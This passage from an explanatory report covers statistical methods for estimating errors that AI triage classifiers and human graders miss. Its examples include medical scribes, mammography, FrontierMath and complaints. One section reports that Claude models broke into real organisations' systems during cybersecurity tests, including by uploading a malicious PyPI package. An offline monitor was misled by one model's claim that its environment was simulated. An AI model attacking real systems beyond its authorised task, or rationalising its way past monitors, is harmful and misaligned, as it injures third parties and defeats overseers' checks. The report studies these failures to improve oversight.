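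The direction of the error depended on the topic. On easy topics, many documents looked relevant, so the sum was too high and the search ran on too long. On hard topics, most documents looked irrelevant, so the sum was too low and the search stopped early. The model also gave low probabilities to the last few relevant documents, which made recall appear higher than it was. The same problem affects all the errors that AI triage misses, since they all score below the threshold.

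In one search that Yang and colleagues examined closely, about 0.2% of the documents were relevant. Random samples large enough to contain 20 or 50 relevant documents gave a much more accurate stopping point than any of the rules. For the 90% target, they also required about the same total reading or less, because the rules led to so much unnecessary reading.

### New errors, drift and easy test sets

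All three methods rely on how the classifier behaved on known errors or on the probabilities it assigns, so a new kind of error can escape them together. Take the earlier model update that added 4,500 wrong unit conversions, and suppose the classifier scores them exactly as it scores correct outputs. There are now 5,000 missed errors, but no estimate changes:

| Method | What the developer sees after the update | Estimated missed errors |
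|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 180 of 200 flagged, 4,500 caught | 500 |
| Labelled test set | 2% flag rate, same recall and false-positive rate | 500 |
| Calibrated scores | same sum over the remainder | 500 |

Agreement between the methods is weak evidence that their estimates are correct in this case, because they share the same classifier. Even a small random audit would probably reveal the change.

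Changes to the classifier are easier to handle. If someone edits its prompt or a supplier updates the model behind it, the developer can run the planted errors and the test set through the new version, which takes some computing. The labels remain valid because the outputs haven't changed. When the outputs change because a new model produces them, the developer needs new labels. Planting the old errors in the new outputs would show whether a new style or greater length makes those errors harder to detect, but not which new errors the model makes.

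A test set can also be too easy from the start. Many labelled errors come from user complaints, earlier reviews or a previous classifier's flags, so they are errors that a person or a system has already managed to find. The same weakness limits what Anthropic could learn by checking that its transcript search found incidents it already knew about. An easy test set inflates recall directly. It also distorts calibrated scores. If errors and correct outputs separate cleanly in the test set, calibration will push low scores towards zero, and their sum over the remainder will be too small. In both cases the developer underestimates the number of missed errors.

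Test errors drawn at random from live outputs would avoid this bias, as long as graders recognise them, but finding 200 would take about 40,000 reviews.

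## When graders miss errors too

Most of the calculations so far have treated the graders' verdicts as correct. But graders sometimes miss errors and sometimes mark correct outputs as errors. Missed errors distort the estimates most among the flagged outputs, where errors are common, while false alarms distort them most in an audit of the unflagged outputs, where almost everything is correct.

### End-to-end recall

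Triage catches an error only if the classifier flags it and a grader then recognises it. The share of errors that clear both steps is the end-to-end recall:

end-to-end recall = classifier recall × grader recall

If graders in the running example recognise 80% of the errors they review, end-to-end recall is 90% × 80%, or 72%. They confirm 3,600 of the 4,500 flagged errors and dismiss the other 900 as false alarms. The graders therefore miss more errors than the classifier, which misses 500.

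Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, apply the same formula to lawsuits. If software with 85% recall selects documents for reviewers who also have 85% recall, the process finds 72% of the relevant documents. If the lawyers first narrow the collection with a keyword search that also has 85% recall, the result falls to 61%.

Real reviewers may do much worse than 85%. Grossman and Cormack cite three measurements of human reviewers' recall, which came to about 50%, 52% and 59%. At 59%, end-to-end recall in the running example would be 53%. Some of the misses in those measurements may be differences of opinion, because researchers measured the reviewers against other people's verdicts.

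Courts can overlook the documents missed after the search. In a 2013 case about hip implants, a judge concluded that the process had missed a comparatively modest number of documents. Grossman and Cormack point out that the recall estimate of about 60% covered only the search, so end-to-end recall must have been substantially lower.

### False alarms in an audit of rare errors

Suppose the same graders, with 80% recall, also mark 0.5% of correct outputs as errors. If they read all 980,000 unflagged outputs, they would recognise 400 of the 500 missed errors and mark about 4,900 correct outputs as errors. They would report about 5,300 missed errors, a rate of 0.54%, when the true rate is 0.051%. The earlier flag-rate formula gives the same result when the graders replace the classifier and the false omission rate replaces prevalence.

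In a random audit of 10,000 outputs, these graders would recognise about four errors and wrongly flag about 50 correct outputs. The 95% interval based on these 54 apparent errors runs from 0.41% to 0.70%, far from the true error rate. A larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

The table shows how the result depends on the false-alarm rate. Estimated recall uses the same graders' verdicts on both sides of the threshold.

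| Graders' false-alarm rate | Missed errors recognised | Correct outputs marked as errors | Reported missed errors | Estimated classifier recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 0 | 400 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 400 | 98 | 498 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 400 | 980 | 1,380 | 72% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,898 | 5,298 | 41% |
| 1% | 400 | 9,795 | 10,195 | 27% |

In the first row, graders overlook a fifth of the errors, but the estimate of the classifier's recall is still correct because they overlook the same fraction in the flagged and unflagged sets. Graders' false alarms do bias the estimate, because the unflagged set contains 63 times as many correct outputs as the flagged set.

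A developer can't easily correct for this. By the rule of three, graders would have to read 30,000 outputs known to be correct, without raising a false alarm, to show that their false-alarm rate is at most 0.01%. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help, because it is as sensitive to small mistakes in the graders' false-alarm rate as it was to mistakes in the classifier's.

Labelling mistakes distort test sets in the same way. The newsletter AI-Rx summarises research from *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* on using language models to label radiology reports, which developers then use to test diagnostic AI. When a disease is rare, a 2% labelling error rate can halve the AI's measured sensitivity.

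For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show the disease, and an AI flags 90 of them along with 5% of the healthy scans. If the labels wrongly mark 2% of the healthy scans as diseased, the number of scans labelled diseased rises from 100 to 298. The AI flagged only about 100 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 34% instead of 90%. If 1,000 scans showed the disease, the same labelling error rate would reduce measured sensitivity only to 77%.

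### Why graders may judge the two sets differently

Graders' misses cancel out only if graders overlook the same share of errors in flagged and unflagged outputs. But more than one in five flagged outputs contains an error, compared with about one in 2,000 unflagged outputs. Research on visual search by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues is the best-known evidence for the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The effect may be weaker or stronger when graders read an agent's transcript, because that task differs from searching an image.

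If graders recognise flagged errors more often than unflagged ones, the classifier will look better than it is. Graders who recognised 80% of 4,500 flagged errors but only 40% of 500 unflagged ones would confirm 3,600 and 200 respectively. Ignoring false alarms, estimated recall would be 95% instead of 90%.

Graders can also anchor on the classifier's decision and look for reasons to agree with it. In an elusion test, this would produce the leniency described earlier. Graders might also confirm too many flagged outputs, which would also make recall look too high.

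The other items in a batch may also affect a grader's judgment. Someone who has read hundreds of clean outputs may start to mark trivial flaws, which would add false alarms and make recall look too low. In 2016, Roegiest and Cormack studied how the selection of items for review affects people's judgments in text classification. Because these effects can bias estimates in opposite directions, a developer can't assume that the overall bias is small or guess its sign.

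### What counts as an error in a medical note

Ambient AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft a note for the clinician to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none with real patients, and examined the 565 resulting notes.

Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, proposed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each of those 5,898, and a third model settled disagreements. This process upheld 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them. Typical errors included a wrong dose, an invented patient name, and a physical examination recorded for a telephone call.

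Fox and colleagues then changed the model's instructions for judging 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes. Under the strict instruction, the model was to reject a proposed error if rejecting it was at all defensible. Under the lenient one, it was to keep the error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
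|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Given the same evidence, the same model upheld more than eight times as many errors under the lenient instruction as under the strict one. Fox and colleagues treat neither count as correct, because nothing outside the experiment shows which standard is right. Some apparent grading mistakes are therefore disagreements about what counts as an error. For example, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A written rule about headings would remove most of that gap, even if the reviewers became no more skilled.

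In AI triage, the estimate would be badly wrong if the team reviewing the flagged set and the audit team applied different standards. If the audit team counted only one in every 8.5 errors that the other team would have counted, it would report about 59 missed errors instead of 500, and recall would appear to be 99%.

The census is also incomplete. Nobody checked the 7,780 proposed errors that Claude Opus 5 rated as unimportant, and the study does not estimate how many errors all twelve searches missed. Fox and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They also build commercial evaluation tools, though they used none of their products in the study and released their prompts and verdicts.

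Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples of the panel's decisions without knowing what the panel had decided. They saw 33 errors that the panel had upheld and 13 that it had rejected, and they accepted 45 of the 46 as genuine, including all 13 rejected ones. Fox and colleagues say this can't show whether the flags were accurate or the clinicians tended to accept whatever they were asked to check. Adding invented errors that the clinicians should reject would have helped to separate these explanations, because the 13 rejected items came from those the panel itself had rated as important.

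The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in Taylor and colleagues (2026), where physicians graded 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinics. Both methods probably undercount omissions, so the agreement doesn't validate either figure.

### Errors in 6.2% or 24.4% of notes

Fox and colleagues also describe an August 2026 preprint by Bergman, Liu and colleagues, who all have ties to the company that makes the AI scribe they tested. They compared the scribe's notes with clinicians' own notes on 385 simulated consultations in five countries. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%.

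With one AI note per consultation, that is about 24 notes against 94. If the 94 include all 24, the two reviewers disagree about 70 notes. The truth could lie at either end:

- If all 94 notes contain errors, the clinicians found only about a quarter of the bad notes.
- If only the clinicians' 24 do, the automated reviewer wrongly marked 70 of 361 sound notes, or 19%.

To find out which figure is closer to the truth, the researchers would first have to define what counts as an error, since the clinicians may have noticed some flaws and thought them too minor to report. New reviewers could then judge the 70 disputed notes without knowing who had marked them. The new reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the roughly 290 notes that neither original reviewer marked, since both may have missed errors there.

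One new reviewer per note wouldn't be enough. In another study Bergman led, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians' agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Mixing flagged and unflagged outputs

A developer can make graders treat the flagged outputs and the audit sample more alike by shuffling them together and hiding the classifier's scores. With 20,000 flagged outputs and an audit sample of 10,000, about 15% of the items in the combined queue contain errors. Graders can't tell which items come from the audit sample, so they can't review those items less carefully.

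*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) argues that estimates of recall are valid only if they rest on independent judgments of relevance, a condition that lawyers seldom meet. It presents two ways to insert blind judgments into a document review and illustrates them with litigation over an insurance company's accounting before its collapse. The goal is to compare the review's recall with the recall people would have achieved by reading every document. This comparison can be fair even if people make mistakes, because it doesn't assume that exhaustive human review is perfect.

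Mixing flagged outputs into the audit sample adds no grading work if the developer plans it before grading begins. If graders have already finished the flagged set, the developer can mix in some of those outputs to be graded again. Adding 3,000 of them would raise the share of outputs with errors in the audit sample from 0.05% to about 5%, and would also show how often graders contradict their earlier verdicts.

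Blinding works less well when graders can guess the source, for example because the classifier flags mostly long transcripts. Blinding also doesn't remove false alarms, and it may add to them. Graders who expect an error in one of every seven outputs may be quicker to see one in a correct output, and nearly every output in the audit sample is correct.

### Second readings and adjudication

A second grader can remove many false alarms, depending on how the developer combines the verdicts. The graders in the table are hypothetical, each with 80% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate. Their mistakes are independent in the first three rows. In the last row, the second grader repeats a fifth of the first grader's false alarms.

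| An output counts as an error if | Missed errors recognised | Correct outputs marked as errors | Reported missed errors | Estimated classifier recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader marks it | 400 | 4,898 | 5,298 | 41% |
| Either of two graders marks it | 480 | 9,771 | 10,251 | 30% |
| Both graders mark it | 320 | 24 | 344 | 89% |
| Both mark it, some false alarms shared | 320 | 980 | 1,300 | 69% |

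Requiring both graders to agree lowers their combined recall to 64%, but it removes almost all the false alarms, which brings estimated recall close to 90%. The last row is probably more realistic, since an ambiguous output can mislead both graders. Having the same language model label each output twice would be weaker still. AI-Rx gives the example of models that label "No features of malignancy" as malignant, and a second run could easily repeat that misreading.

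Even experts disagree often enough to matter. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists checked radiology reports from two hospitals for errors. At the first hospital, they gave the same verdict on 97.9% of the reports. The published agreement rates imply that both found an error in about 40 of every 1,000 reports, and only one did in about 21. If graders in the running example disagreed a tenth as often, the number of unflagged outputs they disagreed on would still be about four times the number that contain errors.

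The two radiologists settled their disagreements by consensus. An AI developer can save effort by adjudicating only the outputs that graders mark as errors in the audit, which is about 54 second readings in the sample of 10,000. If adjudicators remove all 50 false alarms and keep the four real errors, the estimate is about 400 missed errors and a recall of 90%. Adjudication is unnecessary for the flagged set, because its 78 or so false alarms hardly affect the count of 3,600 errors that graders confirmed there.

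This works only if adjudicators are willing to overrule the graders. If they accepted 45 of every 46 items, as the clinicians in the scribe census did, they would remove about one of the 50 false alarms. The developer can test this by giving them some correct outputs as though a grader had marked them as errors.

Adjudicators can also overrule graders too often, especially if they look only for the error they expect. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted false claims in source passages and had three language models answer questions from the altered text. The same models then judged the answers against the original passages. Some judges flagged answers that seemed to avoid the planted claim, so the flags looked like false alarms. But when people reviewed 25 of these cases, they confirmed none as a false alarm. Some answers contained a different error, some repeated the planted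 claim, and others were unclear. Adjudicators therefore need the full grading standard and all the evidence the graders had.

Adjudicating only the outputs that graders marked as errors can lower the reported error count but never raise it. If graders overlook one of the five errors in the sample, it stays among nearly 10,000 passed outputs, and rereading those to find it would double the grading work. The developer could instead plant 200 errors in the sample to estimate the graders' recall. However, this would raise the share of outputs with errors from 0.05% to about 2%, which might make the graders read more carefully.

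### AI assistance for auditors

An AI assistant could help graders miss fewer errors. In a blinded comparison at the two hospitals, the language model Qwen3 had higher recall than senior radiologists at finding errors and assigning them to the right category. In AI triage, however, the assistant may miss the same errors as the classifier. The only errors in the audit sample are ones the classifier has already missed, so an assistant's recall there may be much lower than on a general test.

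If graders rely on such an assistant, the audit can become less accurate even as their work on flagged outputs improves. For example, they might recognise 95% of flagged errors but only 40% of unflagged ones. They would then confirm 4,275 flagged errors and report 200 unflagged ones, giving an estimated recall of 96%.

Selvam and Ghosh found little sign that judges overlook their own model's errors. When a model's answers repeated planted false claims, the same model acting as judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to flag them than the other two models were on the same answers, with an interval from 2.7 points less likely to 1.7 points more likely. But the claims came from altered passages, and the judges had the originals to compare them with, so the experiment is weak evidence about errors that come from a false fact the model learned in training.

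AI and human graders are more likely to both miss omissions. In a companion paper to the scribe census, language models were tested on notes with known errors. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 on notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with a missing fact, where guessing would score 0.5. The review *For the record* explains that people also find omissions difficult because they have to notice something that isn't there. A classifier that catches invented facts but passes omissions would leave the omissions in the remainder, where neither an AI assistant nor an unaided grader is likely to notice them.

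Results were better in the companion paper, where a model listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. At that false-alarm rate, the assistant would raise about 270 false alarms in an audit of 10,000 outputs, few enough for people to check. Graders should record their own verdicts before they see the assistant's list, so that the developer can count the errors that the graders and the assistant each found alone.

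## Missed errors that surface later

Some errors that both the classifier and the graders miss surface later. A woman whose mammogram was read as clear finds a lump, an investigator searches old records again with better tools, or a customer complains. These routes can reveal errors so rare that a random audit would almost never include one, but what they reveal is not a random sample of all missed errors.

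### Following up every negative

Breast screening programmes can count nearly all the cancers they miss, because a missed tumour often keeps growing until a doctor diagnoses it. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled screen. Cancer registries record diagnoses wherever they happen, so researchers can look up everyone who had a negative screen without retesting them.

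The 864 cancers in the mammography data from Bernstein and colleagues include 148 that radiologists had missed at the screening exam. The published counts show how the AI model Mirai would have done on each group:

| Mirai threshold | Exams above it | Recall on the 716 cancers radiologists found | Recall on the 148 they missed | Recall on all 864 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25% | 80% | 45% | 74% |
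| 0.05 | 64% | 96% | 87% | 94% |

Without follow-up, a hospital could have tested Mirai only on the 716 cancers that radiologists found. It would have estimated recall at the 0.20 threshold as 80% instead of 74%, and it would not have known that Mirai also gave low scores to more than half of the cancers that radiologists missed.

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of missed errors. Some are fast-growing tumours that were not yet visible at screening, so no reader could have caught them. Other tumours were visible but missed, and grow so slowly that nobody diagnoses them during the follow-up period. The count therefore depends on how long researchers wait, and 12 months of follow-up will usually reveal fewer misses than 24.

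MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used follow-up to compare two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each exam. In the other group, AI software sent the riskiest exams to two radiologists and the rest to one, which reduced the reading workload by about 44%. The trial's interval-cancer results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, cover the two years after screening:

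| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was not much worse than double reading, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

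Sensitivity improved by more, mainly because radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, but the total was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Part of the difference could be chance, but some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that would have surfaced after two years or never. Radiologists in the standard group would have missed similar cancers, and follow-up would not have revealed those misses. If both groups had contained 355 cancers, 82 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 77%, not 80.5%.

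At least one radiologist read each exam in MASAI, so the trial provides little evidence about AI triage in which nobody reviews the exams the AI doesn't flag.

Most AI outputs have nothing like a cancer registry. A user who gets a wrong date or an invented citation may never find out, or may have no reason to tell the developer. Even when a user does report an error, the developer may be unable to connect the report to a particular output. Some errors do surface without a registry. Forecasts can be checked against what happened, and customers eventually tell their bank about many fraudulent payments. A crash shows that code is faulty, but a wrong number returned without a crash may go unnoticed.

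Follow-up is also slow. The women in MASAI had their exams in 2021 and 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in 2026. With a delay that long, a developer that replaces its model every few months would learn the recall of a triage system it no longer uses.

### A wider search of Anthropic's transcripts

A developer can search again for errors that don't surface on their own. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data sets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar during cybersecurity tests.

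Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Within a day, the review found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

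To get through so many transcripts quickly, Anthropic had an AI agent search them, but the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A scan of the missed set found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system.

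Anthropic then searched much more widely:

1. It gathered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity.
2. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
3. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That wording leaves room for milder ones.

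### Coverage failures and classifier failures

Anthropic's account suggests that the first search missed the fourth incident because of a coverage failure. The transcript was not in the set under review, so no classifier could flag it. In a classifier failure, by contrast, the classifier evaluates the error but gives it a low score.

The distinction matters because most methods for estimating missed errors deal only with classifier failures. A random audit of the unflagged transcripts among the original 141,000 could not have found the fourth incident, however large the sample. In the running example, suppose a logging fault had left another 50,000 outputs, with 250 errors, off the developer's list. Audits of the million listed outputs would still give a recall of about 90%, but recall on all the outputs would be 4,500 out of 5,250, or 86%.

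A developer can look for coverage failures by comparing its list with a record kept for another purpose, such as the computing bill or the log of scheduled test runs. Anthropic found its gap in a similar way, when it had to put together a set of transcripts for someone else.

In a separate test, Anthropic ran several of its newer safeguards on the incidents to see which would have caught them. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. One set of offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 but caught the others.

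In that incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public site programmers use to install most Python software. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. The monitor accepted this reasoning and concluded that the model was causing no real harm.

In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A monitor might therefore be harder to mislead if it judged the model's actions before reading the model's explanation of them.

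Monitors that look for this kind of reasoning could also miss incidents in which the model reasons differently. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Opus 4.6 never described its environment as a simulation. The model treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1%.

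### What finding four out of four can show

Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents, so its measured recall is 100%. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, this would be weak evidence. A search that missed just over half of all incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, so the exact binomial lower limit on recall is only about 47%. To show recall above 90% by the same standard, the search would have had to find 29 out of 29.

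The four incidents involved seven test runs. Finding all seven would raise the limit to 65% if the runs were independent, but four were repeats of the same test in which Claude attacked the same target.

The four incidents were also not a random sample. Anthropic had found three of them in a one-day review, which suggests that they were fairly easy to spot. All four occurred in tests built by the same company, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left a long record. An intrusion that took five minutes in a different kind of test might be much harder to find. True recall could therefore be below 47%.

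A random audit can't settle the question either. The initial scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. To show that they contain fewer than 100 incidents, reviewers would have to read about 14 million of them at random and find none, which is more than Claude read in the second stage. Planting simulated incidents in different kinds of transcripts would take less work and would at least show where the search is weak, though the search might not catch real incidents at the same rate. A developer could also focus its audit on transcripts from tests similar to those where incidents had occurred, but that would leave most transcripts of unfamiliar kinds unread.

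METR's investigation is a more independent check. Under an agreement with Anthropic, METR initially has eight weeks of access to the company's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Because METR is investigating the four known incidents, its work may explain them better without estimating how many others the search missed.

A second review can also change how known cases are judged. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its beliefs, and that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

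### FrontierMath's errors, from 5% to 42%

Searching again can also mean giving the same items to a more capable reviewer. Developers test AI models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians checked each problem before its release. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, report that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20.

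Later estimates were slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%, counting fatally ambiguous questions and errors in the official answers or checking scripts. By then, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. For its calculations, it assumed a 10% error rate, which it considered conservative but had not measured.

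Then AI models helped with the checking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review. In June it released a corrected version, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share changed |
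|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The gap between 5% and 42% is unlikely to be due to chance. If reviewers could have recognised errors in 42% of the problems, a random sample of 20 would have contained at most one such problem only about once in 3,500 tries.

The reviewers could count only the errors they noticed, so random selection was not the problem either. If the early and late figures count the same kind of fault in the same set of problems, the second reviewers recognised only about one error in eight. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a reviewer may check that the official solution looks plausible without working out the answer independently. A larger random sample would have given a more precise estimate only of the errors such reviewers can see.

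AI models that can solve the problems make it easier to notice when an official answer is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an example from January 2026. Epoch had misstated one of its public problems, so the official answer belonged to a different question. Several models had been giving the correct answer to the question as written, which disagreed with the official one.

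### Do the FrontierMath figures count the same faults?

The two figures use similar but not identical definitions of an error. The 7% estimate was for errors that made a problem ambiguous or affected the marking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults behind the 42% as "small but critical errors" and reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the models' rankings stayed similar. The rise suggests that many of the faults had caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, so the faults behind the 42% are probably not mostly typing mistakes.

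Some of the faults may not have stopped models from solving the problems, however. By October 2025, at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which left 125 unsolved. The June update changed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. If every fault had made its problem impossible to answer correctly, nearly all the unsolved problems would have been faulty rather than just too hard. It seems more likely that models got past some of the faults, for instance by guessing what an ambiguous question meant. The early reviewers might have considered some of those faults too minor to count.

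The 2024 review also used an early version of the problem set, before Epoch added the Tier 4 problems. That can't explain much of the gap, because Tier 4 made up only a seventh of the benchmark before the June update and had a slightly lower share of faulty problems than the other tiers.

The difference is therefore probably a mix of errors reviewers overlooked and faults they would have judged more leniently. New reviewers could measure each part by applying the 2024 standard to a sample of the 147 changed problems.

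Epoch's announcements don't explain how the AI-assisted review worked or whether anyone checked the problems the AI passed. A third of 350 is about 117, but Epoch eventually changed 147 problems. Either the AI flagged more problems after the May announcement or people found errors in problems it had not flagged. If the May list was final, the AI had flagged at most about 80% of the faulty problems that Epoch later changed.

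If nobody checked the unflagged problems and every change fixed a real fault, the original error rate was at least 42%. Suppose 15% of the 203 unchanged problems are also faulty, the rate that Dan and colleagues' final review implied for the SWE-Bench Pro tasks their AI audits had passed. About 30 more problems would then need fixing, and the original error rate would have been about 51%.

Even a small random audit would narrow this range. If mathematicians derived the answers to 30 of the 203 problems from scratch and found no faults, at most 17 of the 203 could be faulty. The original error rate would then be between 42% and 47%, provided that the mathematicians recognised any faults in the problems they checked.

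Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists no corrections after the June release. This is only mildly reassuring, because Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in just 2% of the problems eight months before it changed 42% of them.

### Complaints and incident reports

Collecting complaints takes the developer little work, since users do the searching. But an error in an unflagged output leads to a useful complaint only if someone sees the output, recognises the error, reports it, and gives enough detail for the developer to find the output. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40%, 25% and 80%, only 4% of missed errors will produce a complaint that the developer can confirm.

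In the running example, 4% of the 500 missed errors would be 20 complaints. The developer sees the 20 but not the 4%, and the same 20 complaints are compatible with very different totals:

| Share of missed errors that lead to a confirmed complaint | Missed errors implied by 20 complaints | Classifier recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 99.6% |
| 20% | 100 | 98% |
| 4% | 500 | 90% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 69% |
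| 0.1% | 20,000 | 18% |

The 20 complaints prove that the classifier missed at least 20 errors, so recall is at most 99.6%. They set no upper limit on the number of missed errors. To establish even the minimum, the developer has to remove duplicates, confirm that each complaint describes a real error, and check that the classifier had not flagged the output.

Serious errors can produce no complaints. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion or contacted Anthropic. PyPI's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic learned of the incident from its own transcripts, and a developer that relied on complaints would have counted no incidents.

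Changes in the number of complaints are also hard to interpret. Complaints may double because the model got worse, because it gained users, or because a news story prompted people to check its answers. Dividing complaints by the number of outputs corrects for growth in use but not for changes in how often people notice and report errors. Complaints could also fall while missed errors rise tenfold, for example if an update replaces 500 invented citations, which readers can look up, with 5,000 wrong unit conversions, which few people check.

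Reports of software vulnerabilities have a similar problem. Epoch AI tracks flaws that organisations report to a public register. It found that reports of serious flaws rose sharply around the time Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding such flaws. If the model caused the increase, much of it reflects better searching rather than worse software, because many of the flaws would have been there already.

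A developer could estimate the reporting rate by comparing complaints with a random audit. If the audit estimates 500 missed errors and users reported 20, the rate is about 4%. But that rate is only as precise as the audit, and it will change with the users and the kinds of error the model makes. It also averages errors that users report often with errors they rarely report.

Complaints are more useful as leads. If three users report wrong unit conversions, the developer knows which outputs to sample heavily in the next audit and which errors to plant.
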